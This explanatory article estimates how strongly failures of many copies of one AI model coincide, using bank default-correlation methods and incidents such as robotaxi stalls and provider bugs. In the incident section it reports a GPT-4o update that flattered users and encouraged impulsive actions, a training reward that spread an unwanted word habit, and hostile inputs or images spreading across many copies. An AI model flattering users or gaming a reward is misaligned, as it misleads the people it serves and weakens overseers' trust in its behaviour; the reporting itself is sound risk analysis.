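# Estimating how far copies of one AI model fail together, and testing whether their failures are independent

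## What does it mean for failures to be independent?

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a written request, into an output. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so a company can run thousands of copies at once, each serving a different customer or working on a different task. Every copy fails occasionally. The total harm depends both on how often each copy fails and on whether the copies fail together or at different times. A complaints desk can handle ten wrong payments a day, but three thousand in one afternoon, after 299 days without any, are a crisis, even though the daily average is the same.

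Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A bank expects some borrowers to default (fail to repay), and in an ordinary year its income covers the loss. The danger is a year in which many borrowers default together. Bankers, supervisors and statisticians have developed ways to estimate how strongly defaults go together and to check those estimates against later years. Researchers and insurers now ask how strongly the failures of AI models go together.

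An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own input, context (the documents and earlier messages it works from) and random sampling, since a language model normally picks each next word partly by chance. A *version* is one fixed set of weights, so an update creates a new version. A *deployment* is a model put to use in one setting by one operator, such as a retailer's customer-service assistant, and it usually has many instances. A *failure* is an event defined beforehand, such as a refund to the wrong person, that either happens to a given instance within a given period or does not. The definition has to include the period, because a failure probability of 1% per day is very different from 1% per request. Below, Y is 1 if an instance fails and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability that Y is 1.

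### Two instances

Two failures are *independent* if learning that one instance failed doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides for reliability engineers, starts from a rule that holds for any two components: the probability that both have failed is the probability that one has failed, times the probability that the other has failed *given* the first failure. If the failures are independent and each has probability p, the probability of both is p².

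Correlation measures the departure from p². The covariance of two yes-or-no indicators is the probability that both equal 1, minus p². Each indicator has variance p(1 − p). Dividing covariance by variance gives the *failure correlation* ρ, which is how Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, define the correlation between two defaults. Solving for the joint probability gives the form that appears in *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019):

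P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p = 1%, two independent instances fail together with probability 0.01%, or once in 10,000 periods. With ρ = 0.05, the probability is 0.0595%, about six times as high. If one instance has failed, the chance that the other fails too is then almost 6%, compared with 1% under independence. A small ρ has a large effect when failures are rare because p² is so small.

Two yes-or-no events are independent exactly when their correlation is zero. Three or more events can be dependent even when every pair is uncorrelated. Suppose two instances fail according to separate fair coin flips, and a third fails exactly when only one of the first two does. Every pair has zero correlation, yet any two outcomes determine the third. A table of pairwise correlations can therefore miss dependence among three or more instances.

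### Many instances

The number of failures among N instances is the sum of their indicators, and its mean is Np whatever the correlation. Its variance is the sum of N individual variances, each p(1 − p), and of N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair, each ρp(1 − p). Collecting terms gives

Var(number of failures) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) follows the same steps for the average of several answers from a language model. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, a term from survey research, where people in the same village or household tend to give similar answers. Dividing N by the design effect gives the *effective number*, N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ], which is the number of independent instances whose failure rate would vary as much as that of the N correlated ones.

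With 1,000 instances and p = 1%, the mean is 10 failures. If the instances fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3.1, and a day with 20 failures is very unusual. If ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 51 and the standard deviation is about 22.5.

| Instances | Mean failures | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.05 | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
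| 10 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 22.5 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 223 | 19.96 |

Correlation has little effect in a small group, but in a large one it almost entirely determines the effective number of independent instances, which levels off just under 20. For any positive ρ, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many instances the operator adds. This limits what the operator can learn as well as safety. A single day's results from 10,000 instances estimate p about as precisely as 20 independent trials would, and 20 trials of a 1% event will usually contain no failures.

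### Conditional independence

So far ρ is only a number. One way to produce it is a *common factor*, a shared circumstance that raises or lowers the failure probability of many instances at once. Let θ be the failure probability on a particular occasion, varying from occasion to occasion with mean p. Suppose that once θ has its value, the instances fail or succeed separately. They are then *conditionally independent*: independent given the occasion. Two instances on the same occasion fail together with probability θ², and averaging over occasions gives the mean of θ², which is p² + Var(θ). Comparing this with the earlier formula yields

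ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)]

Suppose a die roll determines each day's failure rate. On average, no instance fails on five days in six, and on the remaining day each instance has a 6% chance of failing, independently of the others. The mean is 1%, Var(θ) is 0.0005 and ρ is about 0.05, as in the table. Failures are independent given the type of day, but they are correlated if the type of day is unknown, because the first failure reveals that the day is bad. Independence and conditional independence are therefore different claims, and either can hold without the other.

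The shared circumstance can also be the task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the same programming problems five times each. They treated runs on the same problem as independent, with a success probability that varied by problem. Their formula for the correlation between runs is the identity above, and their estimates range from 0.59 to 0.95. Software engineers knew long before language models that separately written programs fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this with Eckhardt and Lee's "difficulty function", the probability that a program fails on a given input.

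A correlation of this kind applies only to instances that share the circumstance. Two instances that work on the same hard problem share its difficulty, but if their problems are drawn separately at random, variation in difficulty adds nothing to their correlation. A correlation estimated from repeated runs on one task therefore cannot be assumed to hold across a deployment where each instance has a different customer.

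The general result behind the mixture identity is de Finetti's theorem. Events are *exchangeable* if their joint probabilities stay the same when their labels are swapped, as when an operator has no reason to tell instance 17 from instance 612. An endless sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no events behaves exactly as though θ were drawn at random once and each event then occurred independently with probability θ. The events can't be negatively correlated, because the variance of θ is never below zero. Finite groups can have some negative correlation, but *Exchangeable Bernoulli distributions* (2021) notes that the lowest attainable value goes to zero as the group grows. For 1,000 instances it is about −0.001. Diaconis and Freedman's *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) shows that, for yes-or-no events, the probabilities for any k members of an exchangeable group of n differ from those of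 some mixture by at most 4k/n, or 0.0004 for 10 instances out of 100,000.

The theorem guarantees that some θ describes the failures, but it does not identify the cause or the shape of θ's distribution. The values of p and ρ do not determine that shape either. For example, a fleet could have a 0.9% failure rate on ordinary days and, on about one day in 490, a *common shock*, a single event that makes half of all instances fail. The mean would still be 1% and ρ would still be 0.05, as with the die. A fleet of 1,000 would then have 50 or more failures on 0.2% of days, compared with about 15% of days with the die, but about 500 instances would fail on those days instead of 60. Frey and McNeil compared four smooth distributions of θ with the same p and ρ and found that they diverged only beyond the 99th percentile. That is reassuring if the distribution is smooth, but it helps little with rare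 shocks. The popular beta-binomial model draws θ from a beta distribution, which is smooth. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) calls two of the model's assumptions critical and impossible to verify: that the group could be part of an endless exchangeable sequence, and that θ follows a beta distribution.

### Varying circumstances and unknown constants

The same mathematics covers two different situations. In the die example, θ changes from day to day. Suppose instead that the die was rolled only once, before release, and nobody saw the result. The version then either never fails or fails 6% of the time, for as long as it is in use. In this case θ is fixed and the same for all the copies, but the operator doesn't know its value.

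On the first day, the two situations have the same p, the same ρ and the same probability for every possible count of failures, so they can't be told apart. If conditions vary, the average failure rate over a year comes out close to 1%, and good and bad days keep occurring. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the yearly average is either 0 or about 6%. In that case, one day with 1,000 instances produces either no failures or about 60, which reveals the rate. From then on, the failures are independent for anyone who has seen the result.

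Testing before release reduces uncertainty about a fixed failure probability p. It does much less about circumstances that will change after release, for which an operator needs reserves or a way to keep some instances from being exposed to them. Both problems occur in real deployments, and updates blur the distinction because each new version has a new unknown p. Over a long series of versions, uncertainty about each version's p becomes variation in p over time.

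### What rests on independence

The most common calculation multiplies a failure rate by a number of uses. This gives the correct expected number of failures whatever the correlation, provided that the rate from testing also holds in use. Correlation does change the chance of at least one failure. For 1,000 independent instances with p = 1% it is 99.996%, but with the die it is only about 17%, since most days have no failures. Multiplication can also mislead when the failure probability differs from one request to the next, because a small test can miss the dangerous requests altogether. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore extrapolated from the requests most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour, and could forecast its emergence at up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

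Voting among copies relies heavily on independence, since the hope is that a majority will seldom be wrong together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Votes from different models can overlap too. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge whether software packages use cryptography, and calculated that the five votes were worth about 1.6 independent ones. But their calculation uses agreement between votes, and good judges also agree because they are right. Five perfect judges would always agree and so would count as one independent vote, which is why a failure correlation has to be calculated from errors.

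Insurers can predict their total losses when they pool many independent policies. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions. It assumes that users are independent, then lists what breaks that assumption, including a decline in model quality that raises every user's consumption at once. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), an executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that reaches many clients together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives an example of a shared cause outside the technology, a single court ruling that widens liability for all AI developers. However, it also observes that most application developers keep backups with other providers, which limits the damage from any one model.

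*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes that the failure correlation within a fleet on one base model is near one. It gives no credit for diversification, so the fleet's capital charge is the sum of the agents' individual charges. At ρ = 1 and p = 1%, the whole fleet fails together 1% of the time, and otherwise no agent fails. This is plausible for a flaw that one event triggers in every agent, but it looks too severe for everyday errors on unrelated tasks, so the assumption is better read as a cautious bound than as an estimate.

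Banks have the most developed methods because a large part of their capital depends on this quantity. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), published by the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards for bank capital, divides credit losses into expected losses and the peaks above them. A loan's expected loss is the probability of default times the amount outstanding times the share of that amount the bank will not recover. A portfolio's expected loss is the sum of these, regardless of correlation, and banks cover it through pricing and provisions. Capital covers losses above that level. In a portfolio of many small loans, the risks specific to individual borrowers cancel out, leaving the risks that affect many borrowers at once, which the Basel rules represent by a single factor. Frey and McNeil show that in a large portfolio of this kind, the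 loss in a bad year grows in proportion to the number of loans, so adding more loans brings no further diversification benefit. They also warn that small changes in the assumptions about dependence can change extreme losses a great deal, and that good data for settling those assumptions are scarce even in banking.

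## Why would copies of one model fail together?

Copies of an AI model have several common factors, whereas the Basel rules assume only one for borrowers. An operator can tell these factors apart only if its log records, for every failure, the input, the operator or product the instance was working for, the server, the time and the version. If failures are common on one server or version and rare elsewhere, that server or version is probably a factor in them.

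### Similar inputs reaching the same weights

If one copy handles an input badly, any other copy of the same version probably will too. When users ask about unrelated things, this shared weakness appears only as a low, steady failure rate. Failures coincide when many copies receive similar inputs at the same time.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut caused many of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco to stall. About a third of the city lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driving software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote worker for confirmation, and the car waits for the answer. The best figures come from Waymo's filing to the California regulator (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these the car eventually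 drove on by itself; in the rest, 63 at most, someone had to retrieve it. The total includes ordinary traffic delays, and Waymo did not say how many stops were due to dark lights. The first hours went smoothly, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that a city supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars at a city hearing the following March.

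A failure rate measured beforehand would almost certainly have given no warning. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller outages. This time, more cars requested confirmation at once. If remote workers can answer 600 requests an hour, they can handle 500 with little delay, but at 700 the backlog grows by 100 every hour. To foresee this, an operator would have had to estimate the requests per car in a citywide outage, multiply by the size of the fleet and compare the result with the number its staff could answer. The time and location of the failures reveal this cause, but the software version doesn't help if the whole fleet runs the same one. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out.

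Shared weights can also give every copy the same steady habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). When the company later grouped responses by the personality users had selected, the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. During training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. But the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, and GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality, used such words more than GPT-5.4 had. Grouping responses by personality therefore revealed where the habit began, but not how far it had spread through the weights. A pre-release test would have caught the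 habit only if it had counted these words.

### Shared instructions, tools and data

Most copies begin with a system prompt, standing instructions that an operator places before every user's message. A bad line in that prompt reaches every conversation in the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case in Claude Code, its programming assistant. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line limiting the length of the assistant's messages, after several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. In a broader set of tests run later, performance fell by 3% on one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The rate measured beforehand gave false reassurance because the first tests were too narrow.

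Two earlier changes had already caused complaints. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Each of the three changes reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked scattered. The most useful field in a log would have been the product in use, because customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code's defaults and instructions, had none of these problems.

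Copies may also depend on the same outside service. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters reported that at least 100 cars stopped, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000, so up to about one car in ten stopped. If each of 1,000 cars had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping that evening, the chance of ten or more stopping would be less than one in nine million.

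凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that 80 to 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, and attributes the stop to lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to halt in place. That rule is sensible for a single faulty car, but with dozens of cars on main roads it caused severe congestion and several rear-end collisions, although police reported no injuries. The lost-contact explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. In early September, after service had partly resumed, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Baidu had still not published the cause.

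Apollo Go had by then driven more than 190 million kilometres without a safety driver, according to Singh. A failure rate per kilometre from that record would have been very little help in predicting this event, because the record tested the cars against a lost connection only when they had lost one. Deliberately disconnecting the cars would have been a more informative test. A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, requires cars to cope by themselves when communications or remote help fail.

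Shared data can also make copies fail together. If a retailer's refund page is out of date, every instance that reads it can give the same wrong answer. Reviewers can trace these errors to the page from the log only if it includes the documents each instance retrieved.

### Shared servers

Providers spread requests over many machines, and some of the machines may be faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

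Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got many poor answers while others noticed nothing. Requests from one conversation were strongly correlated, which increases the design effect. If all 50 requests in each conversation went to the same server, the design effect would be 50, and 1,000 requests from 20 conversations would give only as much information about the misrouted share as 20 independent requests.

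Variation in the rate over time adds correlation between requests from unrelated users. Calculating that correlation would take the rate for every hour, and only two rates were published. Suppose the rate had been 0.8% for 99 hours in every 100 and 16% in the other one. Two requests from the same hour would then have had a correlation of about 0.024 in whether they went astray. A single hour's traffic, however heavy, would have given at most as much information about the average rate as about 41 independent requests.

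Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, a bug in the compiler that translates code for those chips, sometimes excluded the most probable next word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Since symptoms and rates differed between platforms, the server was the field to group failures by.

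A failure rate measured before release could not have included faults that arose afterwards. Even tests on live traffic might have missed them at first. If the wrong servers had spoiled an extra fifth of the answers they gave, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.16 percentage points when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and by 3.2 points when 16% were. Anthropic said the damage was hard to detect because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

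### Updates that reach everyone

An update can change every copy within a day or two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the effect, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a log, such a fault starts when the version changes and stops when the old one returns. OpenAI did not publish the share of affected answers, so outsiders cannot compare the size of this event with that of Anthropic's event.

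OpenAI tested the update before release, and the results generally looked good, both in offline evaluations and in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The fault was in the weights, so the small test group had the same faulty model that everyone else received later. A modest sample of conversations could have revealed the fault if OpenAI had measured sycophancy. In San Francisco, a small test could not have revealed the problem, because a handful of cars would never have overloaded the remote workers.

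### One attacker, or one copy affecting the next

A message that breaks one copy will probably break others, so an attacker who finds one can send it to thousands of copies. The failure rate in ordinary use gives almost no warning of this, because attackers look for the worst input and ordinary users rarely send it. The attack appears in the logs as nearly identical text from many accounts, but a provider has to compare inputs across customers to see it, and privacy rules can restrict this. For example, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to user conversations while they were looking for the 2025 faults.

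Copies can also pass failures on to each other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how well the model could answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. The loss from one rewrite is small, and it predicts the total only if it is compounded along the chain. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which one hostile image spread through as many as a million simulated agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

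During the San Francisco power cut, some problems also spread from car to car. Every confirmation request lengthened the wait for the other cars, and SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reported that the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for firefighters and police. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to clear up if the operator treats each car "as independent rather than as part of a broader system". To distinguish failures that spread from failures with a shared cause, an operator needs a record of the order in which copies failed and which copies were in contact.

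### What differs between copies

Copies of one model would fail together if nothing differed between them. Different inputs are the main reason their failures differ, since a question about a parcel and a question about a tax form may not trigger the same weakness. Copies lose this protection when their inputs are alike.

Random sampling can make copies give different answers to the same input. The draws are independent, but every copy draws from the same probabilities. If the model gets an input wrong 95% of the time, two copies will both be wrong about 90% of the time, so sampling helps very little. If it gets an input wrong half the time, both copies will be wrong only a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues found high correlations between runs on the same programming problem, which suggests that many problems are closer to the 95% case.

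The third difference comes from rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first it gets 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of additions. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI lab Thinking Machines gave a model the same request for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The model wrote 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the lab made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified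 software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Copies can word their answers differently without failing differently. In long calculations, though, rounding can change the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the most probable token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a short set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. On a set of 500 problems it was about 1 point, and with more precise arithmetic it fell to nearly zero on both. Reasoning models write long answers in which the two most probable tokens are often almost tied, so a tiny rounding error early on can change which token is chosen, and with it the rest of the answer. But all requests on one server share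 its type of chip, and those that arrive together share its load. Rounding may therefore make copies on different machines diverge more than copies running together on one machine.

### The case against alarm

Providers run the same model on more than one kind of machine. The 2025 misrouting affected Sonnet 4, the stray characters appeared in three models, and Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug only in a fourth, Haiku 3.5. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms were mostly unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect either platform. Central control also speeds up repairs, as when OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about a day.

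Many operators also keep a second provider as a backup, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observed of application developers. This works well in an outage because an error message or a missing answer can trigger the switch automatically. It helps much less with the quality faults at Anthropic and OpenAI, where answers kept arriving and mostly looked normal. The second model may also have similar weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues point out that high training costs keep the number of leading models small and that those models' training data overlap considerably. They recommend using different models, releasing updates gradually and monitoring for correlated behaviour. Gradual release can still miss faults, since Anthropic already tried changes on small groups first and the 2025 faults got through.

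These incidents don't show how often copies fail together, because companies usually write up the ones that customers or the press have already noticed. A fault that made thousands of copies slightly worse for a week may never appear in any log.

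## How do banks estimate the correlation between defaults?

A list of incidents shows that failures sometimes coincide, but estimating their correlation also requires data from periods when almost nothing failed. Banks have this data because they record how many borrowers they had each year and how many defaulted. The rating agency Standard & Poor's, which grades companies by credit risk, has such counts from 1981 on. Banks and supervisors usually estimate the correlation from these counts using a model with a single common factor.

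### The one-factor model

The model starts from an idea that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. A company defaults if, on the date its debts fall due, its assets are worth less than it owes. Asset values move unpredictably, so a lender can treat the change over the coming year as a random number. Oldrich Vasicek later extended the idea to a whole portfolio by splitting that number into a part that all borrowers share and a part that belongs to one borrower:

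Z = √ρ·Y + √(1 − ρ)·U

Z is the borrower's hidden credit quality. Y is the common factor, which the Basel Committee interprets as the state of the global economy, and U is the borrower's own luck. Y and every U are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The square roots keep the variance of Z at ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. Two borrowers share Y but have different U's, so the correlation between their Z's is √ρ × √ρ = ρ, called the *asset correlation*. Below, ρ always means the asset correlation. Banks call the failure correlation between two borrowers the *default correlation*.

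A borrower defaults if Z falls below a threshold. For the borrower to default with probability PD, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(PD), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to x. For a PD of 1%, the threshold is −2.33.

Now hold Y fixed. The borrower defaults if √ρ·Y + √(1 − ρ)·U is less than Φ⁻¹(PD). Moving the Y term to the other side and dividing by √(1 − ρ) leaves U alone on the left, and U is standard normal, so

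PD given Y = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ·Y) / √(1 − ρ) )

Once Y is fixed, only the separate U's still vary, so defaults are conditionally independent. The formula therefore gives one particular distribution for the varying failure probability θ. In a large portfolio, the year's default rate is very close to θ. With a PD of 1% and ρ = 20%, the rates are as follows.

| Common factor Y | Share of years at least this bad | Default rate |
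|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% |
| −1 | 16% | 1.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| −3.09 | 0.1% | 14.6% |

The default rate is below 0.5% in half of all years. A few very bad years raise the average to 1%, so a lender that has not yet been through one will underestimate the loans' risk.

### Asset correlation and default correlation

The asset correlation and the default correlation are different numbers. For two borrowers with a PD of 1% and an asset correlation of 20%, the two-variable normal distribution gives a 0.034% probability that both default, meaning that both Z's fall below −2.33. If defaults were independent, the probability would be 0.01%. The default correlation is the difference between these probabilities divided by PD × (1 − PD), or 0.024% / 0.99%, which is about 2.4%.

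Default correlation is much smaller than asset correlation because the hidden qualities of two companies can rise and fall together for years without either crossing a threshold that only one company in a hundred crosses. The gap depends on the PD. An asset correlation of 20% gives a default correlation of 0.6% if the PD is 0.1%, and 5.8% if the PD is 5%. Estimates for real borrowers show a similar gap. Düllmann and Scheule (2003), in *Asset Correlation of German Corporate Obligors*, estimated an asset correlation of 9.4% and a default correlation of 3.3% for large German firms in the weakest of three credit classes.

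For 1,000 loans, a default correlation of 2.4% gives a design effect of about 25. Someone who mistakenly put the asset correlation of 20% into the same formula would get about 201 and overstate the variance of the number of defaults eightfold.

### Working from yearly default rates

Suppose a bank had 1,000 borrowers in each of ten years, and 4, 3, 6, 31, 18, 7, 3, 2, 5 and 21 of them defaulted. The method of moments finds the asset correlation that would make default rates vary as much as these did.

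There were 100 defaults in 10,000 loan-years, so the estimated PD is 1%, or 10 defaults a year. The squared differences between the yearly counts and 10 add up to 874, and dividing by 9 (one less than the number of years) gives a variance of 97.1. Part of this is binomial noise, the variation that would appear even if every year were equally risky. Its variance is 1,000 × 1% × 99% = 9.9, and subtracting it leaves 87.2. Dividing by 1 − 1/1,000 to correct for the finite number of borrowers gives 87.3. Dividing by 1,000² converts this from counts to rates and gives 0.0000873, an estimate of Var(θ). Dividing that by PD × (1 − PD) = 0.0099 gives a default correlation of 0.88%. The model produces this default correlation when ρ, the asset correlation, is about 9.5%, a value found by trial and error.

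Subtracting the noise matters most when there are few borrowers. Düllmann and Scheule simulated twenty-year records with a true asset correlation of 9%. With 100 borrowers, estimates made without the subtraction were too high by 6.6 percentage points on average. With the subtraction, the average was nearly right, but in 12% of the runs the noise exceeded the observed variance, which left a negative variance.

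Maximum likelihood instead finds the PD and ρ that would have made the recorded counts most probable. For any given Y, the probability of 31 defaults among 1,000 borrowers follows from the binomial formula. A computer averages that probability over all values of Y, does the same for every year, multiplies the ten results and searches for the PD and ρ that make the product largest. *Estimating asset correlations from stock prices or default rates* (Düllmann, Küll and Kunisch, 2008) gives a shortcut for large portfolios, which starts by applying Φ⁻¹ to each year's default rate. Under the one-factor formula, the converted rates have variance ρ/(1 − ρ), so if their variance is V, the estimate of ρ is V/(1 + V). For the ten invented years, V is 0.106 and the estimate is 9.6%. This is so close to 9.5% partly by luck, since the shortcut ignores the binomial noise.

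### Why years matter more than borrowers

Ten years of records contain ten draws of Y, however many borrowers there were. If the same ten default rates had come from a million borrowers a year, the binomial noise would be negligible and each year's PD would be known almost exactly. A standard 95% confidence interval for ρ would still run from about 5% to 28%, because ten values give only a rough estimate of the variance of the process that produced them.

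Adding borrowers helps while the binomial noise is large compared with the real variation between years. The two are equal when the number of borrowers is about one divided by the default correlation, here about 113, and well above that number extra borrowers add little. Düllmann and Scheule simulated 1,000 borrowers with a true asset correlation of 9.8%, and the typical error of maximum likelihood was about 5.9 percentage points with five years of data, 4.3 with ten and 3.2 with twenty. Düllmann and colleagues used 5,000 borrowers and a true value of 10%, and for a PD of 1.2% found errors of 5.7, 4.2 and 3.0 points. The error was almost the same with five times as many borrowers, but it nearly halved with four times as many years of data.

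The same limit applies to AI instances. Thirty days of logs contain at most thirty observations of any factor that changes from one day to the next, however many instances the operator runs.

### Short records give low answers

Estimates from short records are imprecise and, on average, too low. Very bad years contribute most of the variance but seldom occur. With a PD of 1% and ρ = 20%, about four in five ten-year records contain no year with a default rate above 5.5%. Records that do contain such a year show too much variance, but they do not fully offset the others, because an overestimate of the variance raises the estimate of ρ by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Raising ρ from 0 to 10% adds 0.9 percentage points to the default correlation, and raising it from 10% to 20% adds another 1.5.

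Düllmann and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 10,000 records for each combination of settings. The average estimates for a PD of 1.2% were:

| Years of data | True ρ 10%: moments | True ρ 10%: maximum likelihood | True ρ 25%: moments | True ρ 25%: maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 17.5% | 21.6% |
| 20 | 9.2% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
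| 40 | 9.6% | 10.3% | 21.8% | 23.3% |

The bias is largest when the true correlation is high, which is also when a low estimate does the most harm. With a probability of default of 0.5%, five years of data and a true correlation ρ of 25%, the method of moments gave an average estimate of about 12%.

Gordy and Heitfield, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, had raised the problem earlier. According to Düllmann and Scheule, the 2000 version of Gordy and Heitfield's work simulated twenty years of data with a true ρ of 9%, and the estimates averaged 7.0% for the method of moments and 7.4% for maximum likelihood. Düllmann and Scheule repeated the simulations with 1,000 borrowers and got 8.1% and 8.6%. They suspected that the original simulations had used fewer borrowers. Gordy and Heitfield's 2010 paper, *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, still describes the biases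 as large for realistic amounts of data. It recommends tying the credit classes together, for example by assuming that they respond to the economy in related ways. This makes fuller use of the same few years of data, but the assumption may be wrong.

All these simulations draw Y independently each year, but real years resemble their neighbours because recessions and recoveries last. Frei and Wunsch (2018), in *Moment Estimators for Autocorrelated Time Series and their Application to Default Correlations*, found that between 1981 and 2016 the yearly default rate of companies rated B by Standard & Poor's had a correlation of 46.5% with the previous year's rate. One reason is that agencies deliberately keep ratings stable through booms and recessions, so the default rate of a rating class moves with the economy. If the correlation shrank by the same factor with each additional year between observations,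 those 36 years would give only about as much information about the variance as 23 independent years.

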